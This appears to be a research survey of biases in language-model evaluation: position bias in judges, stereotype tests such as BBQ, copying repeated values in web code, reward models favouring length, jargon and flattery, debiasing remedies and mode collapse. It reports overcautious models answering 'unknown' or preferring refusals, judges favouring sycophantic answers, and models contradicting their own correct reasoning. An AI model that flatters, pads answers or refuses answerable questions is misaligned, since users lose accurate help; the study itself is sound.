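On the exam questions, PriDe with a 5% sample raised accuracy by 1.2 points and averaging raised it by 4.9. Besides removing the preference, averaging benefits from combining four attempts at the same question. With Llama 30B, PriDe changed 11.8% of the exam answers. Of these changes, 31.4% corrected an error and 25.2% introduced one; the rest exchanged one wrong answer for another. Averaging changed 24.6% of the answers, and 40.8% of those changes corrected an error while 24.2% introduced one.

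PriDe needs little compute only when the model's probabilities are available. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them, so the researchers had to sample 100 answers to each question instead. The method also relies on the preference staying much the same from one question to the next. Estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

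For the open models, these tests used the probability of the first token, but a chatbot normally writes out its answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers and concluded that instruction-tuned models choose more robustly than first-token tests suggest. Evaluators who want to know how a chatbot will behave in use should therefore apply the swap test to its written answers.

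### The order in front of a judge

Developers often use one model to judge other models' work by asking it which of two answers is better. The answers' length and formatting can affect its choice, as can their order, but order is easier to test because it has no bearing on quality. Researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to choose the answer it saw first. Zheng and colleagues point out that this answer was also labelled "Assistant 1", so GPT-4 might have favoured the number. An evaluator would have to swap the labels separately from the texts to distinguish the effect of the label from that of order.

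The basic swap test shows a judge each pair of texts in both orders. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the judge picks the same text in both orders 74 times, whichever text comes first 20 times, and whichever comes second 6 times. Random inconsistency would split the other 26 pairs about evenly, so 20 to 6 suggests a bias towards the first position. A common remedy is to count a win only when the judge picks the same text in both orders, and to record a tie otherwise. This keeps the bias out of the final ranking, but it doubles the number of comparisons and leaves 26 pairs without a winner.

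Du, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, measured how often Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, acting as judges, agreed with the majority of human raters on two sets of paired chatbot answers. Swapping the answers' positions raised agreement by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. On one set, for example, Llama's agreement rose from 34.5% to 41.2%.

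A swap test can only find a bias that someone has thought to test for. Du and colleagues therefore developed a method to look for biases that no one has named in advance. Their program searches for two examples that the model represents internally in almost the same way but that have different correct answers. For example, the first essay might be better in one pair and the second essay better in another. If the model represents both pairs alike, it has probably relied on something they share, such as position, and not captured the difference in quality.

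The program discards pairs in which the model got both examples wrong, since the model may not have understood them. It keeps pairs in which the model gave the same answer twice and assigned little probability to the correct answer. It then groups these pairs by similarities in the model's internal representations of them, and GPT-4 describes each group in words. On the judging data, the descriptions included position, length, format and "a confident tone".

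Du and colleagues then added a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that these features were irrelevant to the task. The results were close to those from swapping positions. Llama's agreement with the human raters rose to 43.3% on one set, compared with 41.2% for swapping, and reached 40.5% on the other, compared with 42.7%. The descriptions derived from Llama also improved GPT-4's results, but by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. The search needs access to a model's internal representations, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide.

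### The name or group of a person

To test for stereotypes, evaluators change who the people in a question are. The most widely used test of this kind is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It has 58,492 questions in nine categories, including age, religion and disability. Each question offers two people and some form of "unknown" as possible answers.

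*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives the example of a board meeting that started late because a man and a woman were late, and asks who the secretary was. The text contains no evidence, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that answers "the woman" has probably relied on a stereotype. This is an ambiguous context in BBQ's terms. The clear version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the correct answer becomes the man.

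BBQ also pairs each question with its opposite. If a model answers "the girl" both when asked who is bad at maths and when asked who is good at it, it is favouring the word "girl" rather than applying the stereotype. The benchmark swaps the groups and the order in which they appear so that neither detail can skew the results. In some questions, names such as Robert replace words such as "man". Two of the larger models that Parrish and colleagues tested relied more on gender stereotypes when the people had names.

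None of those models, all from before ChatGPT, answered more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Between 56% and 77% of their errors matched the stereotype, depending on the model. They did much better on clear questions, but their accuracy was still up to 3.4 points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it. For gender, the gap exceeded 5 points in most models.

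Parrish and colleagues also defined a bias score. Let s be the share of stereotyped answers among all the answers that name a person. Then

score on clear questions = 2s − 1

score on ambiguous questions = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and −1 means every answer goes against it. A model that answers all the clear questions correctly scores 0, because exactly half of the correct answers follow the stereotype.

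The ambiguous score combines how often a model names a person with how often that choice follows the stereotype, so it can hide a strong leaning. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) tested six models on 570 ambiguous questions about gender. One model, pplx, named a person in 8% of its answers, and 81% of those followed the stereotype. Another, Kev, named a person in 13%, of which 59% followed it. Yet their bias scores were almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.02. Across the six models, the rate of naming a person ranged from zero to 61%.

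A model can therefore lower its bias score by answering "unknown" more often. A model that always answers "unknown" gets every ambiguous question right and has no measurable bias, but it fails every clear question, including the one about the man who took the notes. The clear questions are included to expose this, so a remedy needs good scores on both kinds.

Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero on BBQ does not show that a model is unbiased. BBQ has only a few dozen templates in each category, and they cover stereotypes from the English-speaking United States.

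### Remedies that did or did not preserve accuracy

Some recent remedies make models ignore relevant evidence. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), a study of how to train models to follow written principles, reports scores on 2,052 ambiguous and 2,052 clear questions. The researchers gave the models safety principles, deliberately harmful principles or no principles.

| Model and principles | Ambiguous questions correct | Clear questions correct | Bias score on ambiguous questions |
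|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, none | 25.7% | 86.9% | 0.250 |
| Original model, safety | 92.4% | 48.8% | 0.040 |
| Original model, harmful | 4.5% | 89.4% | 0.302 |
| Specially trained model, harmful | 98.2% | 10.8% | −0.006 |

The safety principles reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions by 84%, but the model then failed more than half of the clear questions, which gave enough evidence for an answer. Its bias score on clear questions did not fall. The specially trained model with harmful principles scored as almost perfectly unbiased on ambiguous questions but answered only about one in nine clear questions correctly. The researchers attribute such results to a tendency to reply "unknown".

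An evaluation that leaves out the clear questions would miss this side effect. *DeFrame* (2026) proposes a remedy for biases that depend on how a question is framed, but it scores only ambiguous BBQ questions and counts a refusal as "unknown". A model that refused every question would therefore score 100%.

The trade-off is avoidable, at least on this benchmark. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model scored 97% on both ambiguous and clear questions, the highest in its comparison for each type. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that two methods that leave the prompt unchanged reduced bias on ambiguous questions with little loss on clear ones.

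The method of Du and colleagues had mixed effects. Warning Llama 2 about the stereotypes that the program had found raised its overall BBQ accuracy from 47.6% to 51.5%, but the same warning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 90.7% to 87.0%. On UNQOVER, an older benchmark of questions that lack enough evidence to answer, GPT-4 improved from 88.9% to 98.7%. The warning may have made GPT-4 answer "unknown" more often, which would explain both of its results, but Du and colleagues do not give separate figures for ambiguous and clear BBQ questions, so this is a guess.

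Reasoning before answering also helps with ambiguous questions. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. The model answered 84.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly with reasoning and 26.1% without, and its bias score (here on a scale of 100) was 6.6 with reasoning and 13.1 without. The best additional remedy raised accuracy to 88.4%.

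Developers of the largest commercial models publish broader assessments. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias, and very rarely refused harmless requests in that area. A low refusal rate does not rule out the excessive caution that BBQ detects, because a model that replies "unknown" has not refused.

### Repeated patterns on a web page

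A model can also give too much weight to what surrounds the item it is asked about. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested this in *Pattern over Pixels* with a task from web development, where programmers use models to turn a picture of a page into code. They chose 30 real web pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of boxes ("cards") or a menu, and changed the width of one card or the font size of one line of text to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the normal value. They then gave the model a screenshot of the altered page and its code, with the altered value blanked out, and asked for the missing number. In the code, all the neighbouring elements had the value 100%.

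The bias rate is the share of answers that gave 100%, the neighbours' value. Each of five models answered 360 questions about cards and 360 about text, then answered them again with small rectangles covering random parts of the screenshot. The table gives the results without the rectangles.

| Model | Cards: bias rate | Cards: accuracy | Text: bias rate | Text: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.3 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 13.9% |
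| ChatGPT-5.3 | 69.4% | 8.3% | 66.9% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9% | 14.4% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 8.1% | 79.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.8% | 6.4% | 88.1% | 5.6% |
| Mean | 69.8% | 21.2% | 80.2% | 7.9% |

The models ran in March 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Bias was lower when the exception was easier to see. The mean bias rate was 50.7% for cards at 80% of the normal width and 82.2% for cards at 110%. Cards in the middle of a stack, with normal cards on both sides for comparison, produced less bias than those at either end. The random rectangles raised the mean rate for cards by 4.1 percentage points.

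The neighbours' value was always 100%, so the models may have copied it from them or favoured it because it is so common in web code, much as GPT-3 favoured common words. Running the same pages with neighbours at 90% would distinguish between these explanations. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to match the neighbours, since it described the goal as recreating the named group of elements.

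Only the two OpenAI models reported how many tokens they used for reasoning. ChatGPT-5.3 used none in 56% of its answers, and 93.2% of those answers were "100%". When it used around 64 tokens, the bias rate was 40.8% and accuracy was 21.3%. The other 38% of answers gave a different wrong number, so answers that avoided the repeated value were often still wrong. The figures were almost the same at around 149 tokens. For Codex-5.3, the bias rate fell from 78.1% with the least reasoning to about 40% with a moderate amount, while accuracy rose from 20.8% to over 45%. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 44.0%, with the most reasoning.

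These figures show only a correlation, because the models controlled how long they reasoned. A model may reason for longer partly because it has already detected the exception on the page.

The other three models sometimes described the exception correctly in their written reasoning and then gave an answer that contradicted it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a card's width at about 118%, rounded this correctly to 120%, and then answered 100% as "most consistent with the pattern". To find out how common this was, Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify all 237 biased answers that came with an explanation. In 14.8% of them, the original model had described the exception and then contradicted it. In 59.1% it had used the screenshot but reported that the element matched its neighbours, and in 26.2% it had reasoned only from the code. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its own description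 in 45.5% of cases, but it supplied only 22 of the explanations.

Longer reasoning might help a model that abandons a correct measurement, but it is less likely to help one that never detects the difference. For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a separate program render the finished code and compare the element with the original screenshot.

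## Length, formatting and flattery in reward models, from 2023

An answer's length, unlike its position, can be related to its quality, since a longer answer may explain more. People often choose longer answers for that reason. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself, along with other features that often accompany good answers, such as lists, technical terms and a friendly tone.

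### How a reward model learns to value length

Most reward models predict raters' choices with the formula given in the first section. It is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. An equivalent form shows that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

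σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ) )

Training adjusts the model to reduce −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over all the pairs that people have compared.

Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 training pairs, mostly because it contained more useful detail. A reward model that cannot detect useful detail can still reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher. The loss is lowest when the longer answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because that margin gives the longer answer a predicted 60% probability of being chosen.

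The model then scores two answers to "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" One is "In 1989", and the other gives the same date in three sentences. The longer answer scores 0.41 higher, so a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the padded one, although raters chose the longer answer only 60% of the time. If the model has also learned to give 0.3 points for a correct date, a padded wrong answer still scores 0.11 higher than a short correct one.

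*A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 paper by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, found that the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons in the open preference datasets it examined (figures cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In reward models trained on such data, this mild imbalance became a strong correlation between length and score.

### Testing one feature at a time

A correlation between length and score does not prove that length affects the score, because long answers differ from short ones in other ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

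For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict. They judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about research on language processing.

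They measure skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer that version, not 50%, since they may have good reason to like a list.

Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but this was not a fault because people liked them about as much.

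The reward models chose the more sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, although people mostly disliked jargon in the controlled pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms may come with real expertise, so raters can favour answers that contain them without liking the terms. The reward models seem to have learned to reward the terms themselves. This evidence is correlational, though, and the researchers did not retrain the models on data without the imbalance.

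Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds training pairs in which only the rejected answer has the feature. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 new pairs.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
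|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. For structure and sycophancy, the original models were already at or below the human rate, so training against these features moved the models further from human judgment. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, barely changed. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9% and reduced the length skew to 45.2%, still above the human rate.

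### Finding biases that nobody listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. Du and colleagues searched for biases without such a list by examining a judge's internal representations, as described in the previous section. More recent methods ask a language model to suggest possible biases and then test each suggestion.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add one of these biases. The judge under study then chooses between the two answers and explains its choice. When the judge gets a pair wrong, the program prompts it to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more mistakes. The teacher then names the biases suggested by these explanations and merges any duplicates.

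To test a suggested bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. BiasScope keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises, and repeats the procedure up to four times. Across seven open models, it kept between 14 and 48 biases per model, and these raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. They included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text exactly, even when a different wording is equally correct.

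BiasScope accepts any increase in errors as evidence of a bias, so some of the biases it lists may be noise. Length is another concern, because the rewritten answers were longer. In a separate test on RewardBench with two judges, rewriting raised the average error rate from 29.8% to 50.6%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to their original length, the rate fell to 32.0%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, but the cuts removed about nine tenths of the increase. The cuts may also have removed the biased passages, so the test can't show whether length or bias caused most of the errors that rewriting added.

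Lai and colleagues also used the biases for training. DPO on an ordinary preference dataset raised Mistral 7B's error rate as a judge from 14.3% to 20.6%. DPO with biased rewrites of the rejected answers gave a rate of 13.3%. This is only one point below the original rate, so most of the benefit over ordinary data came from avoiding the increase in errors.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer receives two answers, along with which one scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference. Another model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. The paper uses DPO to train the explainer to favour explanations that pass.

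For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so each suggestion needs its own test. Passing shows that a behaviour affects the score, but the effect may be correct. For example, a reward model should score direct answers higher. BiasScope avoids this problem by testing on questions with known answers, whereas He and colleagues have to filter out behaviours that improve quality. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six likely biases, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and giving precise-looking uncertainty ranges.

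They then trained reward models on data targeting these biases and, as a control, trained copies on the same amount of general preference data. FsfairX's score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted data, but the general data alone raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain can't be credited to targeting the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data raised the score from 62.6% to 70.4%, and the general data raised it only to 65.1%.

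*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) requires every suggested pattern to be a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for more than five list items. The program can then count the pattern in the whole dataset. UNMASK tests whether the pattern correlates with a particular label in one part of the data, corrects for the number of patterns tried, and repeats the test on another part. It then uses a language model to remove the pattern from a text while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the prediction changes.

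The last step matters because a model may not rely on a pattern that is common in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One pattern had ten times the usual odds of appearing with a contradiction, yet neither classifier relied on it. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six.

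The researchers ran only UNMASK's statistical steps on preference data. In the safety section of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and in another section length and formatting were associated with the rejected answers. These results describe only the benchmark, since no reward model was tested. A strong association can be legitimate, because refusing is sometimes the right answer. UNMASK would miss a bias such as flattery if nobody could write a simple program to detect it.

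### Remedies and what they cost

RM-Bench shows whether a correction removes a reward model's preference for style or reverses it. The benchmark contains correct and incorrect answers, each in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the richer style, so a preference for length helps. In Normal comparisons, the styles match, and in Hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the richer style. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three.

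*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three ways to correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. Length regression, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses many answers to estimate how much of the score is associated with length, then subtracts that amount. The paper's own method, CIRM, identifies neurons in the model whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the question. It holds those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values while the model scores an answer.

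The table gives accuracy for FsfairX with these corrections, and for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B with the data reweighting described below.

| Model and remedy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, no correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
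| Gemma 2 9B, no correction | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighting, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

Length regression overcorrected the reward model FsfairX. The model had done much better when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, but afterwards it did much better when the correct answer was the plainer one. The reversal did not show in its average, which stayed the same.

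CIRM avoided this trade-off, but it did little to reduce the bias on FsfairX, where accuracy on Hard comparisons fell slightly. When FsfairX chose the training examples for a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, CIRM raised the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate was higher with the penalty (44.0%) than with CIRM (39.5%). The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether extra length counts as a benefit to the user.

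Wang and colleagues change the training data instead. Their method, patterning, asks how the reward model would change if a particular training pair counted for more. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model and record each copy's loss on the pair and on the RM-Bench comparisons. The pair's susceptibility is

χ = −Cov( φ, ℓ − L )

where φ is the loss on, say, the Hard comparisons, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss. If copies that handle the pair well also do well on Hard comparisons, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The method combines these values into one weight for each of 74,508 pairs and trains the reward model again. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers exchanged the preferred and rejected answers.

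With three targets, one for each difficulty level, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. Some of the fall was intended, because the target set a higher loss for Easy comparisons. But the largest fall was on safety questions that a model should answer in full. In the Easy version of these, which compares a detailed answer with a shorter refusal, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model preferred the refusal almost as often as the complete answer.

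Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so Wang and colleagues could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. They confirmed this by changing how the method treated those pairs. Using 15 targets, which separate subjects as well as difficulty levels, reduced the overall loss on Easy comparisons to 5.6 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so the gains there may overstate the improvement on other data.

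Ordinary training can also overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the same correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the wordy answers, consistent with the 2023 findings. Several newer models favoured the concise answers and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and this apparently created the opposite preference.

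Fein and colleagues correct this with a probe, a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to one feature. They subtract the average representation of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p. For each new answer, they replace the representation h with

h − α(p·h)p

before the model computes a score. With α at 1, this removes everything that lies along p. For example, suppose a model represents each answer with two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and adds them to get the score. A long wrong answer is (3, 1) and a short correct one is (1, 2), so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 3. Without the length number, the correct answer wins by 2 to 1.

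The probe narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers in both kinds of model, whether they favoured wordy or concise answers. When each model picked the best of 64 answers to a maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The table compares how the four approaches affect scores on general benchmarks. The reward models differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | What it changes | Retraining | Effect on general accuracy |
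|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data (three features) | Adds the feature to losing answers | Yes | About −0.9% on RewardBench |
| Length probe | Removes one direction from the representation | No | −0.8 points on RewardBench 2 |
| CIRM | Fixes selected neurons at their medians | No | +0.1 to +0.2 points on RewardBench |
| Reweighting | Changes how much each training pair counts | Yes | −1.4 or −4.3 points on RewardBench 2 |

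The probe did not cleanly remove flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could already answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this preference, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is useful evidence when the user knows the answer, so the bias and the useful signal seem to share a direction.

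### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting one bias, as the remedies above do, can strengthen another. Training still favors the highest-scoring answers, so if length no longer raises the score, the chatbot may learn to exploit a related feature that does.

Training models to write shorter answers may make them sound more confident, since the easiest way to shorten an answer may be to delete expressions of doubt. Reward models also tend to penalize doubt. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure."

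To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with the score

score = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question. The reward model gives 3.0 to a 60-token answer that explains the chatbot's doubts and 2.5 to a 20-token answer that states the same guess as fact. The cautious answer scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 4 the scores fall to 0.6 and 1.7, so training favours the blunt answer. These scores are invented, but the experiment used the same formula, with λ at 0, 4 and 8 and four training runs for each value.

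| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so at 0.5 the stated confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

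The experiment is less clear about how the penalty caused it. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also have left out facts or reasoning that helped the model answer correctly, which would be an ordinary harm of a length penalty, in addition to any shift towards confidence.

A simplified case shows when substitution should occur. Suppose that length and confidence follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and that the score depends on them linearly. From the formula for ideal training in the first section, taking g points per unit of length off the score changes average confidence by

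−g × c / β

where c is the covariance between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, with c at −0.3, g at 0.05 and β at 0.1, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 0.15.

If c is zero, confidence does not change. Substitution therefore happens only if the target feature is correlated with another feature that the reward model wrongly values. Lamparth and colleagues add that such features are hard to separate from quality because they usually carry some real information about it. The effect will also be negligible if the original bias had little influence on the trained model, or if β is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point. A shift towards a feature that improves answers, such as accuracy, does not count as substitution.

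Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training experiment. They also examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalizing length might have been expected to encourage flattery.

The formula also shows why standard tests can miss the problem. The covariance c belongs to the starting model's own answers, while a benchmark such as RewardBench contains a fixed set of answers from other sources. The same corrected reward model could be harmless for one chatbot, whose short answers are as cautious as its long ones, and make another overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which every score on the fixed test set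 is identical, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer, yet training leads to four different outcomes. The full set of outcomes depends on two measurements of the trained chatbot:

| True quality of its answers | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
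| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Measuring the chatbot's answers with and without the correction is enough to tell these outcomes apart, provided that the evaluator tracks the right biases.

Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' length regression on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer choosing the best answer compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models tended to score longer answers lower after the correction. In three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before. One model also became 3.6 points less accurate at selecting answers to maths problems.

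Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, including Fein and colleagues' probe study, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that the trained or selected outputs improved, but did not report what happened to other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of such outputs. The remedies may still have worked, but the tests could not show whether they had removed a bias or replaced it with another.

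Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two chatbots from different families, either in a short training run or by having it select the best of many answers. Evaluators should report length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. A bias that nobody measured could still have grown, so it makes sense to run a detector such as BiasScope or RewardExplainer again after the correction.

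## Loss of variety across answers, from 2023

To find out whether a chatbot tells everyone the same joke about coffee, someone has to sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state. It named California 95 times and gave only one other state. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. Stories can also collapse onto a few plots or stock character names such as Elara.

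### Preference training and variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured how variety changes between stages of training. They used example summaries to teach a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning with a reward model. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version, at a temperature of 1.

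Their lexical measure counts repeated wording:

lexical variety = number of different word sequences ÷ total number of word sequences

They averaged it over sequences of one to five words and corrected for length, because longer texts repeat more words. Their semantic measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

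semantic variety = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

The two measures can disagree. The example below counts single words and uses invented similarities.

| Pair of answers | Different words | Lexical variety | Cosine similarity | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" / "Hours flow past like water" | 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Time is a river" / "Time is a thief" | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

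The first pair shares no words but repeats one idea. The second pair shares most of its words but contains two ideas.

By both measures, the version trained with reinforcement learning wrote much less varied summaries of the same post. A third measure, which checks whether sentences from different summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the reinforcement-learning version's summaries higher in quality.

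Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. These should differ because the posts do, but those from the reinforcement-learning version were still slightly more alike. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in models that follow general instructions, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

### Similar answers within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,070 open-ended requests from chatbot logs and tested models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

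The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." One company makes both, so the match is not very surprising. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

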